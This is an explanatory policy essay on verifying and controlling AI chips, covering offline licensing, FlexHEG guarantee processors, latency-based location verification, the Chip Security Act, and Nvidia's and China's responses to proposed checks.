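A proof can leave out a chip's physical behaviour. Most proofs about programs assume that memory keeps whatever the program stores in it. An attack called Rowhammer breaks this assumption by reading some parts of a memory chip so often that bits change in neighbouring parts. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto did this to an Nvidia A6000 GPU and reduced one AI model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1% by changing a single bit. A proof about the model's code would still have been valid, because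 the code hadn't changed.

Designers can include more of the physics, but the work grows quickly. Chipmakers already use formal verification for important circuits. One team reported in 2023 that proving a division circuit correct took seven and a half hours of computing. To check a whole processor, engineers still rely heavily on simulation, which tests many cases but not all.

Tegmark and Omohundro recognised this gap and listed a formal theory of physical hardware among the problems researchers still had to solve. They also wanted proofs that a chip would detect every physically possible attack and erase its secret keys in response. That would be a far stronger guarantee than today's protected processors offer against attacks by their owners. It would also give attackers a new way to disable the chip, by setting off its sensors.

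Even a perfect proof about a chip's design doesn't establish that a particular chip follows that design. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack in which someone adds a tiny component during manufacturing. The component stores a little charge each time a program uses a rare instruction, and eventually gives the attacker control of the chip. Ammann lists, among the programme's open problems, how to give outsiders good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system in front of them. Dickson expected this to require continual physical inspections. For an AI chip, inspectors might have to strip sample chips layer by layer and compare their circuits with the approved design, which would destroy those chips.

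## Licences and attestation on AI chips

In several designs for AI chips, the chip would need a signed licence to keep running, or would keep a signed record of its work for someone else to judge. These designs don't require a proof about the workload. Data-centre chips already contain some of the necessary parts, because cloud customers wanted protection for their code and data.

### What the chips already contain

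Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, is the best-documented example. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) quotes Nvidia's product brief, which lists secure boot, protection against loading old firmware, and a way to revoke keys. Ansari adds that Nvidia fuses keys into each GPU at the factory and that the GPU can produce attestation reports.

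| Feature | Usual purpose | What a rule against the owner would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and secure boot | Keeps out altered firmware | Firmware that enforces the rule |
| Rollback protection | Keeps out old firmware with known flaws | Spare protected memory, to record used licences |
| Device keys and attestation | Let a cloud customer check the GPU | Keys that the owner can't extract or misuse |
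| Confidential computing | Hides a customer's data from the cloud company | A record of everything the chip ran |
| Performance counters | Help programmers find faults | Counts that the owner can't change |

The counters track arithmetic, memory use and power, which are relevant to measuring AI training, but whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*). The H100 also has no sealed log of what it has done. Its protections were designed against dishonest customers sharing a data centre, and the attacks on trusted execution environments showed that they are much weaker against the data centre's owner.

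### Licences that run out

Under offline licensing, a regulator gives each chip permission to do a fixed amount of work, and the chip stops when it has used this up. The chip doesn't need a live connection to the regulator.

Petrie designed a version that a chipmaker could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence is a small file containing a chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. The process has five steps:

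1. The owner sends the chip's identity number to the regulator, which signs a licence if it approves.
2. After secure boot, the chip looks in its memory for a licence.
3. It checks the regulator's signature, the identity number and the allowance. The licence number must also be higher than any the chip has used before.
4. If the licence passes, the chip records its number and starts work. Otherwise it does no computing and asks for another licence.
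5. The chip counts down the allowance as it runs. At zero it stops and returns to step 2.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in just under seven days.

The chip never examines the program, so it doesn't have to recognise training. Petrie therefore thought the change would probably be simpler than Nvidia's mining limiter, and roughly estimated three months' work for a proof of concept and six for a sturdier version. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a variant that counts operations or memory transfers instead of cycles. When the licence expires, the chip either shuts down or runs at reduced capacity.

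If a chip records used licences in ordinary flash memory, its owner can copy the memory before using a licence, restore the copy afterwards and use the licence again. Recording them in tiny fuses that can't be reset would prevent this, but Petrie thought a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If each weekly licence used up one fuse, a chip would need 260 to last five years.

Longer licences would use fewer fuses, but an owner could keep using the chip for longer after the regulator withdrew permission. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. That would prevent the reuse of old licences without any fuses, but the chip couldn't start unless someone could reach the regulator.

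An owner could also attack the signature check itself. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes disturbing a chip's power supply as secure boot checks the firmware, so that the check wrongly succeeds. The same type of attack defeated the Xbox One. Petrie accepted that the firmware design was open to physical attacks but thought they would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The mining cards that took up to 48 hours each to unlock give that argument some support, but it wouldn't apply to a software flaw, which an owner could exploit on every chip at once.

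A later design spreads the check across the chip so that an attacker can't disable it in one place. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes thousands of small blocks, each of which separately checks for a licence and stops an essential part of the chip if it doesn't find one. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari considers this budget tight, because smartcard makers have found that protection against power disturbances and leaked signals requires a lot of extra circuitry.

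### Adding up the work of a cluster

Suppose a law requires special permission for any training run above 10²⁶ operations. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second does 3.456 × 10¹⁹ in a day, so the threshold is equivalent to:

> 10²⁶ ÷ (3.456 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A single chip would need almost 8,000 years to reach it, but a cluster of 29,000 chips would need 100 days. Each chip would use 15 of Petrie's example licences in that time, so the regulator would issue 435,000 licences. None of them would show whether the chips were training one large model or doing 29,000 unrelated jobs.

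To enforce a limit on training, the regulator has to know which chips contributed to the same model. Capping the total allowance it gives each company would not be enough, because a company that used the same 29,000 chips to answer customers' questions would reach the cap after 100 days without training anything.

Scher and Thiergart suggested limiting connections between groups of chips, which would make it harder to join many chips in one large training run. Ansari reports a proposal to keep such connections below 1 gigabyte a second. But developers are getting better at training over slow connections. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents, and in one project the computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

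### A secure processor beside the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would link AI chips by tracking the work behind each result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for ARIA, describes a "guarantee processor" that sits between an AI chip and everything else. A sealed enclosure holds both the processor and the chip. If someone tries to open it, the enclosure erases the secret keys, and it could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing fuses.

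For a limit on training, the system would work as follows:

1. The guarantee processor observes the data and instructions going to and from the AI chip.
2. It attaches a signed receipt to each intermediate result, stating how much computing went into it.
3. When other chips build on that result, their guarantee processors add to the receipt.
4. The processors compare the finished model's total with the limit.
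5. The owner receives a signed statement that the model took less than, say, 10²⁶ operations. It doesn't reveal the exact total. If the owner or a government has set the processor to enforce the limit, it can stop the run instead.

Adding up the receipts can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A does 10 units of work and sends the result to chips B and C, which do 5 units each before combining their answers. The true total is 20, but the receipts from B and C each record 15 because both include A's work, so adding them gives 30. The processors therefore have to track where each unit came from.

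A developer could also hide computing in the training data by training a large model, having it write millions of examples, and training a smaller model on them. If the smaller model's receipts don't count the computing used to make that data, they leave out most of the total. Petrie and colleagues list this as an open problem but think researchers can probably solve it.

The original idea, described in the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), was more ambitious. Instructions had to pass through the extra processor before the AI chip could load them. David Dalrymple, who conceived the system, wanted it to enforce internationally agreed rules without reporting anything to anyone. The 2025 report, to which he contributed, concluded that early versions probably couldn't do this. For example, a chip that searches a program for security holes can't detect whether its user means to fix or exploit them.

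Dalrymple also wanted to stop future updates from adding surveillance. For that, someone would have to define terms such as "backdoor" in a formal language and write permanent firmware that applied the definitions correctly. The difficulty is much the same as writing a safety policy for proof-carrying code, except that nobody could correct a mistake later.

Petrie and Aarne compare four places to put the check. Building it into the AI chip gives the best security, but needs the chipmaker's help. They estimate that the new chips would displace older ones in frontier AI 3.7 to 7.9 years after that work began. If a chipmaker had started in April 2025, when they wrote, this would have happened between late 2028 and early 2033.

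Firmware and software are quicker to change but depend on whatever security the chip already has. The remaining option is to fit a separate device to existing chips, though an owner could disconnect it more easily. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, since a chip in a large training run has to send its results through it. They also considered a device that would read the GPU's memory directly, but Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects customers' data, blocks outside devices from doing so.

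One guess is that AI companies would tolerate extra costs of 1–2% in normal conditions, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong political support. For 29,000 chips at $30,000 each, 2% would be about $17 million, 5% about $44 million and 20% about $174 million.

### Compliance-locked chips

Baker and colleagues describe a combination of licences and records. The chip signs a certificate for each job, stating which code and data the job used and what it produced. An inspector's software checks the certificates against the rules and, if they comply, signs a licence for the next period. A chip that doesn't receive one slows down or stops. Even an undeclared data centre would soon become useless, because its chips couldn't get new licences without certificates for their work.

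The scheme fails if a chip can run a job without producing a certificate, or if the operator disguises one model as another in the records. Baker and colleagues think that secure boot could force the chip to certify everything, but they consider disguised models and data an unsolved problem. The lock also does not affect chips made without it, so inspectors would have to watch the factories and find older clusters by other means.

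One proposal is a milder version for countries that won't let a foreign inspector switch off their computers. A few of the country's own chips would sign the licences, and the inspector would monitor all communication with those chips. The inspector couldn't veto a licence but would know that it existed, so an undeclared data centre couldn't keep running without revealing its existence.

### How secure the designs are

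All these designs assume that the chip's security features work against its owner. Baker and colleagues list six reasons to doubt this.

| Problem | Example or consequence |
|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's main hardware security technologies in 2024 |
| Poor security practices | Nvidia's AI chips have no area used only for security, and the company offered outsiders no rewards for finding flaws |
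| Pressure for speed | Better security can slow a chip down or delay its release |
| Untrusted suppliers | A designer or factory could add a hidden weakness |
| Untrusted surroundings | The operator controls the building and the network |
| Permanent flaws | Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion |

The last problem is a good reason to start with devices outside the AI chip. If inspectors find a flaw in a separate monitor, they can replace the monitor and keep the expensive chip. The monitor's designers can also put security ahead of speed. Scher and Thiergart thought in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one kind of FlexHEG in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. They expected most other verification methods to need years of research.

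In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI hardware. Those rated plausible but lacking working prototypes included FlexHEG, meters built into chips, off-switches and methods of proving how a company trained a model, which Ansari considers the most important for an international treaty. The methods ready for use mostly watch or restrict people rather than chips, and included cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, export controls and physical inspections.

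Ansari cites an estimate that leading chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls, and that another four years would pass before enough data centres had them. The controls also depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. If more countries learn to make these chips in the meantime, the controls could arrive too late to cover everyone.

The security a chip needs depends on the aim. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes periodic authorisation mainly to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, and accepts that some owners will defeat it. Ansari suggests that a treaty needs chips that show evidence of tampering rather than chips nobody can break, because inspectors could then catch a government that had altered thousands of them. That standard is more realistic, but it still requires inspections, and checking for tampering wouldn't expose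 a weakness that a chipmaker had built into every chip.

Some newer work tests parts of such a system. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) simulates controls that slow an Nvidia A100 instead of stopping it. When the chip's shared cache, a store of fast memory, was made to respond eight times more slowly, the main calculation in text generation lost 80% of its speed, but prompt reading hardly changed. Shrinking the cache mainly slowed prompt reading instead. The controls needed fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells, which is negligible on a GPU, and took effect within 80,000 clock cycles, or less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

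If training also slowed by 80%, the 100-day run would take 500 days. But Ma and Forzani tested only the use of finished models, in a simulator, and left open what would trigger the slowdown. They also assumed that nobody could alter the chip.

Monfared and colleagues looked for a measurement that doesn't depend on trusted hardware. An inspector sends a GPU a random puzzle, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, and times the answer. A GPU secretly busy with other work should answer late. They tested this on real GPUs and found that delays revealed competing work, though they present the results as clues rather than proof. Some puzzles also use a lot of power and produce a lot of heat.

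A third proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), specifies a device, separate from the AI chips, that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. The operator keeps the data, and the inspector receives only the hashes. Later, the inspector picks records at random and asks the operator to show, in a secure facility, that they match the declared work. If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 of them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

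Optical splitters let both sides watch the same signals, so neither has to trust the other's processor. The device wouldn't stop secret training, but it would make the trained model hard to get out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues haven't built it yet, but they expect a demonstration version to take a small team a few months.

### Who signs, and what happens when licences stop

A chip that requires licences is controlled by both the regulator and the chipmaker. In Petrie's firmware design, the regulator signs the licences, but the chipmaker signs the firmware containing the key that checks them. Anyone with the chipmaker's signing key could sign new firmware that replaces the regulator's key or removes the check. Petrie suggests that several regulators sign each licence, which protects against the theft of one regulator's key but not the chipmaker's. FlexHEG also lets several governments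 share control of firmware updates.

If all three regulators must sign a licence, any one of them can shut down every chip by refusing. If two signatures are enough, no single regulator can do that, and a thief with one key still can't forge a licence.

Withdrawing permission is easier than with Secure Boot, which requires delivering a list of forbidden programs to an unwilling owner. Here the regulator only has to stop issuing licences. But owners would want spare licences in case the regulator's server failed, and Petrie's design allows them. An owner with four spare weekly licences for each chip could continue for about a month after losing permission, long enough to complete a third of the 100-day run. Petrie suggests that before issuing more licences, regulators demand attestation that a chip has used its old ones.

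Spare licences would also help after a power cut. In Petrie's design, a chip loses its remaining allowance when it switches off, so a cluster of 29,000 chips would need 29,000 new licences before it could restart.

Licensing is harder to impose on chips already sold. Petrie suggests that governments require owners to install the licensing firmware, or that owners who refuse lose their warranty or easy access to future chips. Neither penalty would do much to deter someone who had bought enough chips for a forbidden project and meant to hide them. An owner who never updates a chip can also keep exploiting a flaw in its old firmware indefinitely, much as owners could keep using the driver that Nvidia signed by mistake in 2021.

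*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, three of which include offline licensing. It cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. The 29,000 chips in the example are 0.14% of the total. Satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, so an owner might escape notice by dividing the chips among several smaller sites.

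FlexHEG includes a partial safeguard in case the regulator becomes unreachable or falls under one government's control. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip whose licence has expired could fall back on a simple permanent rule, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. Hospitals and small businesses could then keep using their chips, and a hostile regulator couldn't switch off everything. The limit would have to be low enough that an owner couldn't combine many small groups of chips into a large training run, and advances in training over slow connections keep lowering the limit needed.

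## How chipmakers and governments have responded to checks on AI chips

None of these licensing schemes is close to becoming law. The check closest to becoming law is a simpler one called location verification, which shows roughly where a chip is after its maker has sold it but doesn't examine the chip's work or approve it in advance. Nvidia and the Chinese government still objected, partly with arguments critics had used against the Clipper chip and Palladium.

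The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. Usually, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a shell company in a third country, such as Malaysia, imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to about 10,000. A *Financial Times* investigation that Transformer cites found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China this way in three months of 2025.

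The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces the restrictions, has few staff for this work. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips ended up. US authorities have secretly put trackers in some shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). However, a tracker in a box can't locate the chips after someone removes them.

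### Measuring distance by delay

The leading method of location verification adds a timer to the exchange used in remote attestation. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its built-in key, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling in each direction:

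> 5 ms × 200 km per ms = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within 1,000 km of the server. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. So the method can prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it is in China.

Suppose the owner says the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a server there gets a reply from the chip in 10 milliseconds. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 1,900 km away, so a reply from there would take about 19 milliseconds, which rules out Hainan. Each reply time places the chip within a circle around the server, so if a second server in another city also gets a quick reply, the chip must be where the two circles overlap.

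Satellite positioning (GPS) would be more precise than measuring delay, but its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, and owners can fake them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concluded that delay measurements are harder to fake and still precise enough to help enforce export controls.

### What the delay can't show

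The calculation is less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a signal could reach the border and return in under 1.5 milliseconds. Suppose a chip is 20 km from a server in Hanoi. The signal needs 0.2 milliseconds for the round trip, but if equipment along the route adds 2 milliseconds, the reply time shows only that the chip is within 220 km, so it could be in China. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. To place a chip within that distance, the server would need a reply in about a third of a millisecond.

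The calculation also assumes that the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals cover almost 300 km per millisecond, so an owner with a radio link could answer within 10 milliseconds from up to 1,500 km away. A cautious regulator would use the higher speed and accept a less precise result.

The server locates the chip's key rather than the chip itself. If a smuggler left a small computer in Malaysia to relay messages to a chip in China, the replies would arrive too late. But if the smuggler had extracted the key, the computer in Malaysia could sign the replies itself. Researchers have extracted such keys from Intel and AMD server processors, but not from the Nvidia GPU in the same experiments.

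The easiest way to avoid the check is to keep the chip offline. A missing reply is suspicious, but it doesn't show where the chip is, and chips that were never diverted also stop replying because of faults. A shipment of 10,000 chips that all stopped replying at once would stand out, but a few diverted chips might not.

The 20-mile estimate comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which assessed the main options in September 2026. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* found that the best approach would combine delay measurements with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. CSET expected this to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a price it called "feasible but non-trivial", but warned of "significant shortcomings" that had received too little attention.

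CSET recommends that one organisation be responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even if the chip changes hands several times. Otherwise, a reseller could disappear and leave nobody to report the chip missing. CSET also recommends that an independent body certified by BIS operate the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House of Representatives. The act would apply to advanced AI chips sold abroad and, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, would also require exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification.

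The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a more lenient version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the new version and compares its deadlines with those of the original. All the deadlines but the last run from the day the bill becomes law.

| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a basic check | 180 days | 1 year |
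| Companies must report failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Commerce Department assesses stronger checks | 1 year | 2 years |
| Stronger checks, if the department finds them appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment |

If the March version became law in December 2026, basic checks would be due by December 2027. Stronger checks might not come until the end of 2030, or might never come.

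The March text also doesn't define a basic check. The Commerce Department could require delay measurements, but it could also accept only periodic inspections or statements from the companies. Rehman points out that a company expecting an inspection could hide things beforehand. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by making some visits at short notice.

No version of the bill would have chips examine or approve a workload, and Transformer notes that the bill doesn't require a kill switch for turning chips off remotely. A chip smuggled to China would keep working after it failed the check. The people who diverted it would face the penalty, if investigators could find them.

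One optional part of the bill could matter more for future AI rules. It would let the Commerce Department record where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants to make this compulsory because inspectors could later use the record to verify an AI treaty. The record wouldn't show what the chips were doing, but inspectors need to know that a data centre exists before they can check its workloads.

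In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

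*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. As of 4 December, the negotiators hadn't released the final text and Congress hadn't voted on it. Faisal says the bill would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so a law could still leave out the delay method.

### Backdoors, cost and feasibility

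Nvidia set out its objections in August 2025 under the heading "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." It argued that hidden controls in a chip would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit, and cited the Clipper chip as a warning. It also rejected a comparison with features for finding a lost phone, because those are optional and the phone's owner controls them.

This is a good argument against a kill switch, because an attacker who stole the key could disable every chip that obeyed it. It is a weaker argument against a location check, because an attacker who took over the server could learn roughly where chips were but couldn't turn them off. According to Transformer, Nvidia saw the two as the same commercial problem, since either could make foreign customers distrust its products.

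The US government pressed for checks on AI chips, and Nvidia resisted. Nvidia could lose customers around the world, while most of the benefit would go to US security policy. In the earlier disputes over Intel's serial number and Palladium, the manufacturers proposed the features and their customers resisted.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, focused on cost and feasibility. In July 2025, the association and other industry groups called the bill's tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before Congress acted. In March 2026, the association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

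Supporters had evidence that a basic version was feasible. Researchers had already demonstrated the delay method on Nvidia's H100, using servers rented from Google. Colleagues of Erich Grunewald at IAPS estimated that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. They thought a worldwide system would need 100–500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is far less than the $1 billion of chips smuggled in three months, though it doesn't include the cost of inspections.

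The two sides also disagreed about timing. Some critics of the original bill said 180 days was unrealistic, because major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. James Petrie replied that Nvidia's chips already contained the necessary key. One IAPS estimate was that a system could be ready in as little as six months. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several methods that could be in place within about a year, the deadline in the March version of the bill. The trade press was also less doubtful than the industry association. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls the available methods "mature".

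Another objection is that a chip's location may not reveal much. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running ordinary cloud services for an American company or might belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with Chinese ties. The article also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible on a large scale, because chips are inside servers that are often part of complicated systems with several layers of ownership.

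The Singapore example is persuasive. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and a location check will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia. Another bill in the defence package deals with such rentals. The point about scale is less convincing for the delay method, because a chip can respond to a server without anyone tracing who owns the building.

### Nvidia's change of course

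Nvidia also disputed that much smuggling was happening. In 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Over the following year, the company came to accept that smuggling was happening and that some tracking was possible.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the data could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't discuss whether the software could prevent smuggling.

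Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, said in November 2026 that Nvidia had been more open in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his interview with *MIT Technology Review*. He said Nvidia's representatives reacted to the bill's measures with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked about it. Foster also had a reason to present his own bill as practical.

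Nvidia's next step made his account more believable. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia described the software as a way for these customers to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications. The requirement makes it hard to argue that approximate tracking is infeasible, at least for Nvidia, but it does not establish whether the software can catch a smuggler who tries to avoid it.

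The requirement is also narrower than the Chip Security Act, since it applies to only one type of customer. Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 GPUs when Nvidia made the announcement, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's worldwide count. Nvidia gave no start date. A shell company that plans to disappear with its chips has no reason to install the software, but the requirement may work better on established neoclouds that want to keep buying from Nvidia. Nvidia had apparently used this kind of pressure before. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Southeast Asian cloud companies had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

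In 2025, Nvidia defended phone-finding features on the grounds that owners could choose whether to use them. The requirement will take that choice away from neoclouds, though they will still run Fleet Intelligence themselves. CSET's proposal would go further by having an independent body run the servers.

Nvidia acted under heavy political pressure. Lawmakers were asking whether Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, had diverted chips to China. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he hadn't believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. At the same hearing, he admitted that he now thought smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that Fleet Intelligence would help to detect and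 prevent smuggling but that "no company alone" could stop it.

Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would have to be verified before the GPU could connect. Such a law would be closer to the licensing schemes that Petrie and others have designed.

### China's response

China reacted to the Chip Security Act long before the bill had any prospect of becoming law. In July 2025, the US government said it would let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a less powerful chip designed to comply with export rules. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and said American experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and turning them off remotely as already mature. The regulator published no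 evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia published its "No Backdoors" statement five days after the summons.

Over the next few months, according to press reports, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 and told large technology firms to stop ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. In November 2025, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres would have to use Chinese AI chips. Transformer also cites reports of plans to triple China's production of AI chips in 2026.

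The regulator may have been sincerely worried about security, since a government can't easily confirm that a foreign chip has no hidden controls. But the summons also suited China's industrial policy and gave the country something to bargain with in trade talks. Chinese officials had been trying to replace foreign chips for at least a decade before anyone proposed the Chip Security Act.

Beijing objected again in July 2026, when lawmakers moved to add the three bills to the defence bill. It called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). We can infer little from this about its view of tracking in particular, because one of the other bills would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the third would restrict the machines that Chinese factories use to make chips.

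### Whether checks drive buyers away

Opponents of tracking worry that it will push customers towards Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. If foreign governments come to see American chips as surveillance devices, the United States could lose sales and the ability to track the chips those countries use.

China's behaviour gives this argument some support. Its regulator cited the tracking proposals in its complaint, and Nvidia's sales there have suffered. Faisal reports that Nvidia has told investors not to expect any revenue from China. Nvidia has also stopped selling the H200, which is more powerful than the H20 and which Washington allows into China case by case. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips.

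But the American restrictions and China's own policy could explain most of that decline, even without any tracking. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) reports that the United States' decision to allow H200 sales didn't appear to change China's effort to build its own AI technology. If offering China better chips didn't slow that effort, dropping a location check probably wouldn't either.

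China is also a poor guide to how most customers facing the checks would react. The Chip Security Act is meant to find chips that leave permitted countries for China, so it would mainly affect buyers in places such as Malaysia, Singapore, Europe and the Gulf. These buyers couldn't avoid the checks by switching from Nvidia to another American company, because the law would cover all American makers of advanced AI chips. Their main alternative would be Chinese chips, which Transformer described in 2025 as far behind in quality and available in much smaller numbers. Buyers therefore have good reason to accept a check that doesn't slow their work.

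Supporters think checks could increase sales. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that without location verification, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and more exports, which allow more smuggling. If BIS could track the chips, the group says, it could approve more sales. That seems plausible for countries where smuggling is the main worry. However, the March text that Rehman quotes does not require the government to approve more sales in return for tracking.

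Nvidia's new requirement could provide better evidence, because it applies to customers outside China that are free to buy elsewhere. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) notes that the company's compliance measures particularly affect its partners in Malaysia and Singapore. If neoclouds there ordered fewer chips from Nvidia and more from Huawei, the opponents would have a stronger case. But Nvidia is also implementing new US rules on who may rent its chips remotely, so it may be hard to tell whether the requirement or the rules put customers off.
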